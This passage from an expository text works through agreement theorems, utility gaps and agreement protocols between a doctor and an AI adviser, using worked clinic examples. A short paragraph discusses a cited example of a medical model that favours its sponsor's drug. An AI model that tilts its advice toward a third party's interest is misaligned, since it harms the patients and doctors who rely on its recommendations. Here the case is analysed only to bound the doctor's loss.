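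L depends only on the doctor's utilities, so how steeply the adviser's expected utility changes does not affect the bound. If η is zero, the bound is 2Lε, the same as for parties who share a utility function.

In the running example, the two utility functions are equal for waiting and differ by 0.3 for treating. Adding 0.15 to all of the adviser's utilities makes the functions differ by 0.15 for each action.

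| Action and outcome | Doctor | Adviser | Adviser plus 0.15 | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat, ill | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Treat, well | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Wait, ill | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wait, well | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.15 |

No other shift does better, and rescaling does not help because any k above 1 widens the gap when the patient is well and any k below 1 widens it when the patient is ill. So η = 0.15, and the doctor can lose at most 0.3 when the forecasts are equal. Her actual loss inside the disagreement interval is p − 0.2, which approaches 0.3 as p rises to 0.5.

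The full bound is just as tight here. Shifting the doctor's utilities, as in the previous section, reduces L to 0.5 and makes the bound 0.3 + ε. If the adviser's forecast is 0.49 and the doctor's is 0.55, the adviser waits, and the doctor expects to lose 0.35 by following it, just under the bound of 0.36.

Suppose the doctor and the adviser discuss the patient until their forecasts match. This can shrink ε to zero, but evidence about the patient does not change η, so the bound cannot fall below 0.3. The actual loss depends on where they settle. At 0.49, the adviser still waits and the doctor would still lose 0.29. At 0.55, both treat and the loss disappears, though their utilities differ as much as before.

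The gap also gives the doctor a sufficient test for whether the adviser would choose the same action. If her best action leads every other by more than 2η at a shared forecast, it is the adviser's best action too. In the example, her lead exceeds 0.3 when p is above 0.5, so the test confirms that both would treat. When p is below 0.2, her lead is at most 0.2, so the test is inconclusive, although both would wait. A large η also does not always mean that they would act differently. For the cheap pill, η is 0.13 and the bound is 0.26, but the two parties always choose the same action and the loss is zero.

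*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure much like η for a user who consults several AI models. The measure is the largest difference between her utilities and a weighted average of the models' utilities that remains after adding one constant. The paper's theorem, which is about equilibria among competing models, also allows a loss of up to twice this difference. Because the constant is the same for every outcome, the measure can include differences that never affect a choice. For example, the adviser who subtracts 0.4 for every ill patient would differ from the doctor by 0.2 on this measure, although η is zero.

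One of their examples is a medical model that has the doctor's utilities plus a bonus of 0.1 for prescribing its sponsor's drug. Subtracting 0.05 from all the model's utilities leaves its choices unchanged and brings them within 0.05 of the doctor's, so η is at most 0.05 and the doctor loses at most 0.1 at a shared forecast. This makes sense because the model passes over a better drug only when the sponsor's drug has an expected utility to the doctor at most 0.1 lower.

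### Shared information that creates or removes disagreement

A series of tests can move a patient's probability of illness into the disagreement interval and then out of it. Suppose 9 of 90 patients are ill. Before any tests, both parties give each patient a 0.1 probability of illness, and both wait. A first test, whose results both parties see, clears 60 of the healthy patients and leaves 30 with a probability of 0.3, which is inside the interval. A second test on those 30 clears another 20 and leaves 10 patients, 9 of them ill, with a probability of 0.9, which is above the interval.

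| Shared information | Forecasts | Patients they disagree about | Doctor's total utility, own choices | Doctor's total utility, adviser's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 90 patients at 0.1 | 0 | 81 | 81 |
| First test | 60 at 0, 30 at 0.3 | 30 | 84 | 81 |
| Both tests | 80 at 0, 10 at 0.9 | 0 | 88 | 88 |

After the first test, the doctor and the adviser disagree about a third of the patients, because the result is strong enough to change her decision but not the adviser's. The test still leaves the doctor better off. If she defers to the adviser, however, she gains nothing from it, because the adviser still waits with all 90 patients. The second test is strong enough for both of them, so the disagreement ends.

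A perfect test would also end the disagreement, since both parties want to treat the ill and leave the well alone. Certainty has this effect only when the parties prefer the same action at each outcome. An adviser that counts the burden of treatment as 1.2, more than the harm of the illness itself, would never treat anybody. A person who objects to blood transfusion on religious grounds might weigh treatment this way. With no tests, this adviser and the doctor agree about all 90 patients, because both wait when the probability of illness is 0.1. After a perfect test, they disagree about the 9 who are ill, and no further evidence could resolve that disagreement.

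Two parties may also favor the same action only because their forecasts differ. If the doctor's forecast is 0.45 and the adviser's is 0.55, both favor treating, but the adviser would favor waiting if it lowered its forecast to 0.45. Such agreement is a poor guide for a joint decision, for reasons best discussed with the methods for choosing on behalf of both parties.

### Different attitudes to risk

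Two people who care only about money, and prefer more of it to less, can agree on a gamble's odds but disagree about whether to take it. Suppose they can choose between a certain 40 dollars and a gamble that pays 100 dollars with probability p and otherwise nothing. Someone whose utility equals the amount of money takes the gamble when p is above 0.4. Someone whose utility is the square root of the amount takes it only when p is above about 0.63. The disagreement interval runs from 0.4 to about 0.63, and it comes entirely from the difference in how they value additional money.

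Their utility functions represent different preferences, not the same preferences in different units. Denti notes in *Expected Utility* (2015) that an expected utility function is unique up to multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant, and no such change turns a linear function into a square-root function.

Herrmann and colleagues give a case in which the adviser, Bob, is less cautious than Alice. Opening a box yields −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars with equal probability, and leaving it shut yields nothing. Alice values money linearly, so she expects to lose $12.50 by opening it and declines. Bob's utility for each amount is the square root of its size, with the sign kept, which gives −20, 5, 10 and 15. Under the same forecast, opening the box has an expected utility of 2.5 for him, so he would open it.

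Bob accepts a bet that loses money on average, which a risk-averse person never does, so they are wrong to describe him as risk-averse. His utility function shrinks large losses as well as large gains, so losing 400 dollars hurts him only four times as much as gaining 25 dollars pleases him.

Bob's utilities are not in dollars, so this example needs the rescaling in the definition of η. Multiplying them by about 16.7 brings them closest to Alice's. The gap is then about $33, and the bound on her loss at a shared forecast is about $67. She would lose that much by following Bob if the box held −$400 with probability one third and $100 otherwise, since Bob is then indifferent about opening it. With the original forecast, she would lose only $12.50 by following him.

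Seeing inside the box would settle Alice and Bob's disagreement, since both would open it for a known gain and leave it shut for a known loss. Partial information might also settle it. In the example, Bob learns one value that the box does not contain. If he told Alice that the excluded value was −400, both would open the box. If it was 225, both would leave it shut. If it was 25, Bob would still open it and Alice would still refuse, now expecting to lose 25 dollars. If it was 100, Bob would be indifferent and Alice would again refuse.

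### Opposed interests

In the most extreme case, the adviser's utilities are the doctor's with the signs reversed. The adviser's best action is then the doctor's worst, so they disagree at every forecast except 0.2, where both are indifferent between the actions.

Rescaling cannot bring such utilities closer, because increasing the positive multiplier k on the adviser's utilities only increases the gap between them and the doctor's. The best adjustment is to let k shrink towards zero, which amounts to ignoring the adviser's utilities. This gives η = 0.4 and a bound of 0.8, which is the most the doctor could lose through any wrong choice. She would lose that much by failing to treat a patient who is certainly ill.

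Giving such a party better information makes its choices worse for her. Without a test, it would have her treat all 90 patients, for a loss of 9 compared with waiting. After a perfect test, it would have her treat the 81 who are well and leave the 9 who are ill untreated, and her loss would rise to 23.4. The adviser with a threshold of 0.5 would cause her no loss after the same test.

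## Agreement theorems for decisions

An adviser that recommends treatment reveals less than one that gives a forecast of 0.3, because many forecasts lead to the same recommendation. Aumann's theorem assumes that the parties have common knowledge of each other's forecasts, so it does not cover a doctor and an adviser who tell each other only what they would do.

Cave (1983) and Bacharach (1985) independently extended the agreement theorem from probabilities to decisions. According to Samet (2010), in *Agreeing to disagree: The non-probabilistic case*, their result is that if two parties are like-minded and their decisions are common knowledge, the decisions are the same. The parties' decision rule must also satisfy the sure-thing condition.

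### The theorem of Cave and Bacharach

Two parties are like-minded if they use the same rule to choose an action based on their information. The rule assigns an action to every set of possibilities that a party's information might leave open. For example, a doctor and an adviser are like-minded if they have the same prior, utility function and way of breaking ties.

The sure-thing condition says that if the rule assigns the same action to each of several non-overlapping sets of possibilities, it must also assign that action to all the sets combined. The name comes from Leonard Savage, who in 1954 described a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before an election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy without knowing which.

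Maximising expected utility satisfies the condition. If treating has a higher expected utility than waiting in each of two separate groups of patients, it also has a higher expected utility in the two groups together. The groups must not overlap, because otherwise some patients count twice. Suppose three patients are equally likely to walk in and only the second is ill. The probability of illness is 1/2 among the first and second patients, 1/2 among the second and third, and 1/3 among all three. A doctor with a threshold of 0.4 would treat in the first two cases and wait in the third.

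Some sensible rules fail the condition. Suppose the only decision is whether to order a scan that shows for certain whether the patient is ill. A doctor would skip the scan if she knew the patient was ill, and also if she knew the patient was well, but she might order it if she didn't know. If the doctor knows the diagnosis and the adviser does not, it can be common knowledge that she would skip the scan and the adviser would order it, even though they share a prior and a utility function. The condition fails because "no scan" covers two different plans, treating without a scan and waiting without one. If the parties had to name the whole plan, the doctor's decision would depend on the diagnosis, so the adviser would not know her decision in advance.

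An example with forty equally likely patients shows how the proof works. The doctor sees an examination result and the adviser sees a blood test result. Both use the doctor's utilities, so both treat when the probability of illness is above 0.2.

| | Blood test high | Blood test low | Doctor's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination abnormal | 7 of 10 ill | 4 of 10 ill | 0.55 |
| Examination normal | 5 of 10 ill | 1 of 10 ill | 0.3 |
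| Adviser's forecast | 0.6 | 0.25 | |

Each party treats regardless of its own result. Both know the table, so both decisions are common knowledge. The proof that the decisions had to match has three steps.

1. The doctor takes the same action after a normal examination as after an abnormal one. By the sure-thing condition, the rule assigns that action to all forty patients together.
2. The adviser takes the same action after a high blood test as after a low one, so the rule also assigns the adviser's action to all forty together.
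3. The rule assigns only one action to the forty, so the two actions are the same.

Counting the ill patients leads to the same conclusion. The doctor treats whatever the result only if more than 4 of the 20 patients in each row are ill, which makes more than 8 in total. The adviser waits whatever the result only if at most 4 of the 20 in each column are ill, which makes at most 8 in total, so no table satisfies both requirements.

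In general, the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge takes the place of the forty patients. The doctor's information divides this set into separate pieces, and the adviser's divides it in another way. If the decisions are common knowledge, each party takes one action throughout the set, and the three steps apply.

The theorem requires the decisions to be common knowledge, which is a stronger condition than each party knowing the other's decision. In the earlier example of twenty patients, the doctor's forecast for the patient in group A was 0.3 and the adviser's was 3/17. If both have a threshold of 0.2, the doctor treats and the adviser waits. Each knows what the other will do, but the adviser's decision, like its forecast, is not common knowledge, so the theorem does not apply.

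Even when the theorem applies, the action the parties agree on may be wrong given their combined information. Of the ten patients with a normal examination and a low blood test, only one is ill. At a probability of 0.1 both parties would wait, but each sees only one result and treats, at a loss of 0.1 per patient. Telling each other their decisions would not help, because both would have chosen to treat in any case. If they told each other their forecasts of 0.3 and 0.25, each could work out the other's result and both would wait.

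### The flaw and the repairs

The first step of the proof applies the rule to all forty patients together, as if the doctor knew only that the examination result was either normal or abnormal, but she always sees which it was. Moses and Nachum (1990) objected that the theorem relies on applying the rule to combined information that no party in the model could have.

The combined set can be read as describing a doctor who has not yet examined the patient. Samet's 2010 paper explains why, in the standard model, she doesn't simply know less than a doctor who has. People in that model who don't know something know that they don't know it. A doctor who hasn't seen the result therefore knows that she hasn't, and a doctor who has seen it can't know that. Moving from the separate sets to the combined one adds some knowledge as well as removing some, which weakens the reason for expecting the decision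 to stay the same.

Like-mindedness has a similar problem. If the doctor and the adviser use the same rule, it must specify what the doctor would do with exactly the adviser's information, which means knowing the result of the blood test but not of her own examination. Tarbush, in *Counterfactuals in “agreeing to disagree” type results*, reads Moses and Nachum as showing that the standard model cannot meaningfully express either assumption. He adds counterfactual situations to the model so that the sure-thing condition can refer to what a party would believe in those situations.

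The flaw does not affect the example of the forty patients. The parties' rule depends only on the share of patients who are ill, and the share among all forty is 17/40 whether or not anybody has to decide on that basis. The flaw matters more when the rule is an arbitrary assignment of actions to sets, because there is then no average to calculate and the proof relies entirely on the sure-thing condition.

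Aumann and Hart, in *Agreeing on Decisions*, describe their formulation as coherent, free of the flaw, and clear about when the principle applies. Tarbush (2011), in *Agreeing to disagree with generalised decision functions*, sets out the restrictions such a repair can require. In his version, decisions must not depend on interactive information, meaning information about what the parties know of each other's knowledge. The language that describes each situation must also be rich enough, in a sense he defines. If a rule depends only on facts about the patient, "normal or abnormal" is just a less detailed description of the patient, and it doesn't matter who has seen the result. This version would not cover a doctor who asked for a second opinion only when she knew that the adviser had seen something she had not.

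Samet (2010) avoids using the combined information by comparing two people in the same situation. His condition is that if one person knows that another knows at least as much, and also knows the other's decision, the first makes the same decision. He illustrates it with two detectives, Alice and Bob, who trained at the same academy. They collect evidence together until Bob goes home and Alice carries on. Bob knows that Alice has all his evidence and perhaps more, and that she reasons as he does, so if he learns her decision, he should adopt it.

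This condition is too weak on its own. In the clinic with forty patients, neither party knows that the other knows at least as much, so the condition allows the doctor to always treat and the adviser to always wait. Samet therefore adds a third person who knows only what both of the others know, like the detective in his story who gets all his information from television. He requires that this person can also be given decisions that satisfy the condition.

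In the clinic, this role could go to a receptionist who has seen neither result. He knows that the doctor knows at least as much as he does, and her decision is common knowledge, so he would make the same one. For the same reasons, he would make the adviser's decision. He can make only one decision, so the doctor's and the adviser's must be the same. The receptionist actually knows only that the examination was normal or abnormal, so the proof no longer needs a doctor who has forgotten her own result.

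Samet (2022), in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*, proves that a condition on decisions is both necessary and sufficient to rule out common knowledge of different decisions. Suppose the doctor makes the same decision with each of several bodies of knowledge. Then only what those bodies of knowledge have in common can be relevant to the decision. If the adviser also makes one decision across several bodies of knowledge, and these have exactly the same things in common as the doctor's, the condition requires the two decisions to be the same. The result still holds if people sometimes don't realize that they don't know something, provided that whatever they know is true and they know that they know it.

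Samet also calls it essential that the parties have the same interests. In his example, doctors deciding about a patient share the patient's interest. Without shared interests, one party's decision need not give the other a reason to make the same one.

### Common knowledge with different utilities

Suppose the adviser goes back to its own utilities and its threshold of 0.5. Forty equally likely patients each have two genetic markers, and each marker is type X or type Y. The doctor can read the first marker and the adviser can read the second. Patients can be ill only if their markers match.

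| | Second marker X | Second marker Y | Doctor's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First marker X | 6 of 10 ill | 0 of 10 ill | 0.3 |
| First marker Y | 0 of 10 ill | 6 of 10 ill | 0.3 |
| Adviser's forecast | 0.3 | 0.3 | |

Both forecasts are 0.3 whatever the markers are, so the doctor always treats and the adviser always waits. They both know the table, which makes the forecasts and the actions common knowledge. The forecasts are equal, as Aumann's theorem requires, but the actions differ.

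The parties would learn nothing by repeating their forecasts or recommendations, but they would agree on the action if they told each other which marker they had read. If the markers match, the probability of illness is 0.6 and both want to treat. If they don't, the probability is 0 and both want to wait. Over the forty patients, the doctor's total utility is 32 if she treats everyone, and would rise to 36 if they shared the markers. The adviser's is 28 if everyone waits, and would rise to 30. So two parties may have common knowledge that they share a forecast and disagree about the action, yet have evidence that would bring them to the same action if they exchanged it.

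Parties with different utilities still face some restrictions on what they can do. Suppose the doctor and the adviser have their own rules, both satisfying the sure-thing condition. If it is common knowledge that the doctor takes action a and the adviser takes action b, then there is a single set of possibilities to which the doctor's rule assigns a and the adviser's rule assigns b. The proof uses the first two steps above, with each party's own rule in place of the shared one. The doctor and the adviser could therefore have taken this pair of actions even if they had exactly the same information. This result is associated with the economist John Geanakoplos, whose survey *Common Knowledge* (1992) examines what follows when events, actions or rationality are common knowledge.

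If the parties have a common prior, the single set gives them a single forecast p. When it is common knowledge that the doctor treats and the adviser waits, p must lie between their thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. It can never be common knowledge that the doctor waits and the adviser treats, because p would have to be at most 0.2 for the doctor to wait and at least 0.5 for the adviser to treat. Without common knowledge, they can choose these actions, for example if the doctor's forecast is 0.1 and the adviser's is 0.6. So if the doctor wants to wait while the adviser wants to treat, they can still learn something from each other's decisions.

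The result can hold even when the parties' forecasts differ. In the clinic with the examination and the blood test, suppose the adviser has a threshold of 0.65. It then waits whatever the blood test shows, while the doctor treats whatever the examination shows. For a patient with an abnormal examination and a low blood test, the doctor's forecast is 0.55 and the adviser's is 0.25. If neither had seen any result, both forecasts would be 0.425, and the doctor would still treat and the adviser would still wait. The difference between their forecasts is therefore not needed to explain why they disagree about treatment.

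In this result, shared information means what the parties have in common, which may be much less than their combined knowledge. In the clinic with the markers, the result describes two parties who have read neither marker and both forecast 0.3. If they had read both, their shared forecast would be 0 or 0.6, and they would take the same action.

### Trade based on information

When two people sign a contract, they normally have common knowledge that both accept it. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, ask whether private information alone can lead people to such a contract. They assume that:

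- no trader likes risk for its own sake,
- the traders have already made every trade that would benefit some of them without harming others, and
- they agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be given each outcome, though not necessarily on how likely the outcomes are.

Each trader then receives private information. If it is common knowledge that a new trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it, nobody gains from it. If all the traders are strictly risk-averse, they don't trade.

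The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there were a commonly known event in which every trader would accept the trade and at least one would gain. Before the information arrived, the traders could have agreed to make the trade if that event occurred. This would have benefited someone without harming anyone, but by assumption they had already made all such trades.

Milgrom and Stokey's example of a bet shows how the reasoning works and why common knowledge matters. In the clinic version, 100 equally likely patients fall into five groups.

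| Group | Patients | Ill | Doctor can't tell it from | Adviser can't tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20 | Group 2 | None |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | Group 1 | Group 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | Group 4 | Group 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 | Group 3 | Group 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | None | Group 4 |

The adviser pays the doctor a dollar if the patient is ill, and the doctor pays the adviser a dollar if the patient is well. The patient is in group 3. The doctor knows that the patient is in group 3 or 4, where 20 of 30 patients are ill, so she likes the bet. The adviser knows that the patient is in group 2 or 3, where 20 of 30 are well, so it likes the bet too. Each can also work out that the other would accept on the basis of its own information, so learning that the other accepts doesn't change either party's mind.

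They do change their minds if they reason further. In group 1 the adviser knows that most patients are ill and refuses the bet. So when the doctor can't tell group 1 from group 2, the bet can go ahead only in group 2, where 5 of 20 patients are ill, and she should refuse. In group 5 the doctor refuses because most patients are well. So when the adviser can't tell group 4 from group 5, the bet can go ahead only in group 4, where 15 of 20 are ill, and it should refuse too. That leaves group 3, where exactly half the patients are ill and neither side expects to gain, so both refuse if they are even slightly risk-averse.

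Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, traces results of this kind to the fact that more information never makes a perfectly rational decision-maker worse off on average. In a bet, each side could refuse and get 0, so neither loses on average if it uses its information well. Because one side's gains are the other's losses, neither can win on average either.

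People who take their information at face value can lose on average. In one of Geanakoplos's examples, a bet pays 1 in state b, which has probability 3/7, and loses 1 in states a and c, which have probability 2/7 each. A gambler recognises b when it occurs. In state a he thinks the state is a or b, and in state c he thinks it is b or c, because he fails to notice that he would know if it were b. So whichever state occurs, he thinks b is the most likely and takes the bet, losing 1/7 on average, whereas with no information he would have refused it.

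The no-trade theorem also requires the traders' rationality to be common knowledge. Neeman (1996), in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*, shows that without this, traders can trade arbitrarily large amounts even if everyone thinks it very likely that the others are rational, thinks it very likely that the others think so, and so on. According to *Preferences, common knowledge and speculative trade*, the theorem holds even if traders are not risk-averse and disagree about how to interpret the information, provided that their preferences are additive across states and they can make contracts for every contingency.

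Trade based on different utilities needs no difference in information. Suppose a homeowner and an insurer agree that the probability of a fire is 0.01. The homeowner has 250,000 dollars in total, of which 240,000 is the value of her house, and her utility is the square root of her wealth. Without insurance, her expected utility is

0.99 × √250,000 + 0.01 × √10,000 = 495 + 1 = 496.

She would get the same utility from having 246,016 dollars for certain, so she would pay up to 3,984 dollars for full cover. The insurer has many customers and values money linearly. It expects to pay out 2,400 dollars on the policy, so at a price of 3,000 dollars it expects to gain 600. Both sides want to sign, and neither thinks the other has misjudged the risk.

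Milgrom and Stokey's theorem allows this trade because the homeowner and the insurer had not yet made every mutually beneficial trade. Once she has full cover, that reason for trading is gone. Suppose she then discovers faulty wiring and asks to buy, for 3,000 dollars, a second policy that would pay another 240,000 dollars after a fire. A risk-averse owner with full cover would not want it at that price if she put the probability of a fire at 0.01. If the insurer knows this, it can infer from her request that she puts the probability above 0.01, and it should refuse to sell at that price.

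## Agreement protocols when both parties use the decision-maker's utility

The agreement theorems apply once forecasts or actions are common knowledge. They do not show how a doctor and an adviser could reach common knowledge by talking, or how long it would take. An agreement protocol is a rule for that conversation, in which the parties take turns reporting and revising until their reports are close enough. Suppose again that the adviser judges every action by the doctor's utilities, so that both favor treatment when the probability of illness is above 0.2. If the adviser used its own utilities instead, its recommendations could lower the doctor's payoff, and the guarantees for exchanging actions would no longer hold.

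### From common knowledge to conversation

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that if two parties have a common prior over finitely many possibilities and take turns announcing their forecasts, they reach the same forecast after a finite number of rounds. Collina and colleagues note in their 2024 paper on agreement protocols that the number of rounds depends on how many possibilities there are.

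Each announcement either rules out some possibilities that were still publicly open or adds nothing. If two announcements in a row, one from each party, add nothing, then each party could have worked out the other's forecast in advance. Both forecasts are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal. With n possibilities, at most n − 1 announcements can rule something out, so the conversation ends within about 2n messages. This bound is of little use in a clinic, where thirty yes-or-no findings per patient already give more than a billion possibilities.

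Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), removed this dependence by requiring only that the parties come within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ over patients drawn from the prior. About 1/(ε²δ) messages are then enough, however much each party knows.

The bound comes from following the squared error of the forecasts, where y is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. Suppose the adviser has just announced a, and the doctor, having heard it, replies b. Her reply is the best forecast she can make from everything she knows, including a, so

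E(y − a)² = E(y − b)² + E(b − a)².

If there is still a chance of at least δ that the two forecasts differ by more than ε, the last term is at least ε²δ, and her reply has lowered the expected squared error by at least that much. The error is always between 0 and 1, so this can happen at most 1/(ε²δ) times, or 1,000 times when ε = δ = 0.1.

An exact forecast can take many digits to write down. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore distinguishes Aaronson's standard protocol, in which the parties exchange exact expectations, from his discretized one, which also keeps the number of bits small. According to Aaronson, the parties need on the order of 1/ε² bits in total to agree with high probability.

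Computation is a harder problem than message length. After every message, a Bayesian doctor would have to recalculate the probability of illness given her findings and everything both parties had announced. Aaronson also gives a protocol that parties with limited computing power can imitate so well that nobody who examined their knowledge and the transcript could tell them from perfect Bayesians. But Collina and colleagues point out that the imitation requires calculating and sampling from the correct probabilities given any set of findings, which may itself be intractable, and that the number of times this must be done grows faster than exponentially in 1/ε.

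### Calibration instead of Bayesian reasoning

The 2024 protocol does not assume a common prior and requires only that each party be calibrated in a particular way. Patients arrive one after another. For each patient, the adviser, a predictive model, sends a message in odd rounds and the doctor sends one in even rounds. In forecast exchange, each message is the sender's current probability of illness, and the conversation stops when the last two messages differ by less than ε. Both parties then find out whether the patient was ill before the next one arrives. The patients need not come from any fixed distribution.

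Collina and colleagues call their condition conversation calibration. If the doctor is conversation calibrated, 40 percent of patients are ill among all those for whom the adviser sent 0.6 as the third message of the conversation and the doctor replied 0.4. The same has to hold for every round and every pair of consecutive messages, though in practice the other party's messages are grouped into narrow ranges. Conversation calibration requires a party to be right on average given only the last two messages, whereas a Bayesian with a correct prior would be right on average given the whole conversation.

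This is enough to recover Aaronson's bound. Among the patients in the example, the adviser's 0.6 has a larger squared error than the doctor's 0.4, by (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04 on average, as it would if she were a Bayesian. The earlier calculation therefore still works with averages over patients in place of expectations. In the long run, all but a share δ of the conversations end within about 1/(ε²δ) messages, and the agreed forecasts have a lower average squared error than either party's first forecasts.

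Any existing model can serve as the adviser, with its ordinary prediction as the first message. For later messages, the adviser runs a separate calibration procedure for each round and each range of the doctor's last forecast. These procedures learn from past patients, and the proof requires on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) patients. At ε = δ = 0.1 that is a billion, ignoring a constant factor. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

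The procedure also ensures conversation calibration for only one party. The doctor has to be conversation calibrated too, and she can't be made to run an algorithm. The paper proves that a Bayesian with a correct prior meets this condition whoever she is talking to, so the condition requires less than full rationality. Whether real doctors meet it is an empirical question.

For two Bayesians, the long-run result also applies to a single patient. If the pair discussed an endless series of patients drawn independently from their shared prior, the length of the conversation would have the same distribution for every patient. So if at most a share δ of conversations run long, the chance that any given one does is also at most δ.

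### Exchanging actions

If the parties exchanged forecasts, a doctor choosing between ten diagnoses would have to report ten probabilities at every turn. In action exchange, each party instead names the action with the highest expected utility under its current forecast. Both use the doctor's utility function, and they stop when each finds, by its own forecast, that the other's action is within ε of the best available.

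The matching condition on forecasts is decision calibration. Forecasts are decision calibrated if, for every action a,

Σ (forecast − y) = 0, summed over the cases in which a is the best action under the forecast.

Suppose the adviser forecasts a 0.3 probability of illness for each of 100 patients and 0.5 for each of another 100. With a treatment threshold of 0.2, the forecasts imply treating all 200. If 50 of the first group and 30 of the second are ill, neither forecast is calibrated. But the average forecast is 0.4 and 80 of the 200 patients are ill, so the forecasts are decision calibrated. The errors are harmless here because the actual rate of illness is above the threshold in both groups.

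The errors that decision calibration allows can lead to worse decisions. If 10 of the first hundred patients and 70 of the second were ill, the forecasts would still be decision calibrated, but waiting with the first hundred would have raised their average utility from 0.8 to 0.9. Decision calibration guarantees only that no other single action would have been better for all 200 patients together. Because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, decision calibration also guarantees that the average utility a party expects from any one action over those patients equals the average utility the action would bring. The protocol depends on this second guarantee.

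In a conversation, the forecasts must also be unbiased given the other party's last recommendation. Each round has four combinations of last recommendation and new best action to check if there are two actions, and a hundred if there are ten. The number of possible outcomes does not affect this count.

In a round where the doctor replies, we can sort the patients still under discussion by the adviser's last recommendation, a, and the doctor's new best action, b.

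1. In each group her forecasts are unbiased, so on average a and b really bring the utilities that she expects from them.
2. For every patient, she expects at least as much from b as from a, because b is her best action.
3. For every patient on whom she still disagrees with the adviser, she expects more than ε more from b.
4. If she still disagrees about a share δ of all patients, replacing a with b therefore raises average utility over all patients by more than εδ.

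The same holds when the adviser replies, because it uses the same utility function. Average utility cannot exceed 1, so at most 1/(εδ) replies can raise it by this much. At ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 100. The bound for exchanging forecasts contains ε² because changing a forecast by ε may lower squared error by only ε², whereas a disagreement of ε about actions is worth ε in utility.

The four steps count only disagreements that the current speaker perceives. The formal stopping rule in Collina and colleagues also uses the previous speaker's forecast from before it heard the reply. A conversation that continues only because of that outdated forecast need not raise utility, so the count is most reliable for a protocol that stops as soon as the current speaker accepts the other party's last action.

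### A worked conversation

A clinic has 100 equally likely patients. The adviser sees a blood test and the doctor sees the result of an examination.

| | Examination abnormal | Examination normal |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test high | 14 of 20 ill | 3 of 30 ill |
| Blood test low | 3 of 30 ill | 0 of 20 ill |

After a high blood test result, the adviser puts the probability of illness at 0.34 and recommends treating. After a low result, the adviser puts it at 0.06 and recommends waiting. If the doctor followed these recommendations, her total utility over the 100 patients would be 40 + 47 = 87, the same as if she relied on her examination alone.

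The adviser and the doctor now exchange recommendations, with ε = 0.05. When the adviser recommends waiting, the doctor infers that the blood test was low. Her forecast is then 0.1 or 0, so she agrees. When the adviser recommends treating, she infers that the test was high. If the examination was abnormal, she agrees to treat. If it was normal, the probability of illness is 0.1, and she expects 0.9 from waiting against 0.8 from treating. She therefore replies "wait", and the adviser infers that the examination was normal and agrees. The conversation takes at most three messages and changes the action for 30 patients, at a gain of 0.1 each. This brings the total to 90, the most achievable with both results.

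A long conversation is possible only when the first recommendation leaves a lot of utility to gain, so the general bound of a hundred replies is too high for this clinic. Even a doctor who knew every diagnosis would reach an average utility of only 0.96, because treatment is a burden for the 20 ill patients. The adviser starts at 0.87, so utility can rise by at most 0.09. With εδ = 0.01, that allows at most nine replies of the kind the proof counts.

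### Comparing the bounds

Collina and colleagues give bounds with explicit constants for two Bayesians discussing a single patient. Each bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and d is the number of probabilities in a forecast.

| What the parties exchange | Most messages needed | One probability, ε = δ = 0.1 | Ten probabilities, ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 3d/(ε²δ) | 3,000 | 30,000 |
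| Actions | 3/(2εδ) + 1 | 151 | 151 |

The factor of 3 in both rows comes from dividing the permitted failure probability into three parts. Without it, the first bound for a single probability is 1,000, as in Aaronson's formula. The second bound relies on a theorem in which each message raises average utility by 2εδ, but the gains in the paper's own lemma add up to only εδ. The figure of 151 still holds after this correction if the conversation ends when the speaker accepts. A Bayesian's forecasts are exactly unbiased in expectation, so the four steps apply to her directly and give 1/(εδ) + 1 = 101.

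An ε of 0.1 means a gap between probabilities in the first row and a loss of utility in the second. The two happen to match for the doctor because, once her utilities are adjusted, the 2Lε bound limits her loss to 0.1 when the forecasts are within 0.1 of each other. Action exchange therefore protects her equally well against a bad recommendation, with a much lower limit on the number of messages.

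More outcomes make the training longer but not the action exchange. If the parties use the paper's calibration procedure, the number of patients the proof requires grows with the cube of the number of probabilities and the fifth power of the number of actions. Going from two treatments to ten therefore multiplies the required number of patients by more than 3,000.

### Agreement without pooling

In the clinic of 100 patients, exchanging recommendations was enough to reach the best possible total of 90. But the guarantee is only that talking improves on the first recommendations, so the parties may still be far from the best use of their combined information. In the earlier clinic with 40 patients, action exchange stops after two messages because both parties always recommend treatment, whereas exchanging forecasts would have revealed both results. Action exchange is short partly because its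 messages carry less information.

Exchanging forecasts does not always pool the parties' information. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example. Two bits are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other. The doctor sees one bit, the adviser sees the other, and the patient is ill exactly when the sum of the bits is odd. Whichever value a party sees, the probability of illness is 1/2, so both keep forecasting 1/2 however long they talk.

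At a probability of 1/2, they treat everyone, and the doctor's average utility is 0.8. If the adviser told her its bit, she would know every diagnosis, treat only the ill half and average 0.9. For a party who gets 1 for naming the right diagnosis and 0 otherwise, the average would rise from 0.5 to 1. Each bit is uninformative without the other, so a protocol in which each party reports only its conclusion never reveals them.

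### When agreement does pool information

Two kinds of condition rule out such cases. The first is that the parties' information consists of substitutes, meaning that a finding is worth less to someone who already has the other party's finding. Two blood tests for the same infection are usually like this. The hidden bits are the opposite, because learning the first does not lower the forecast's squared error, while then learning the second lowers it from 0.25 to 0.

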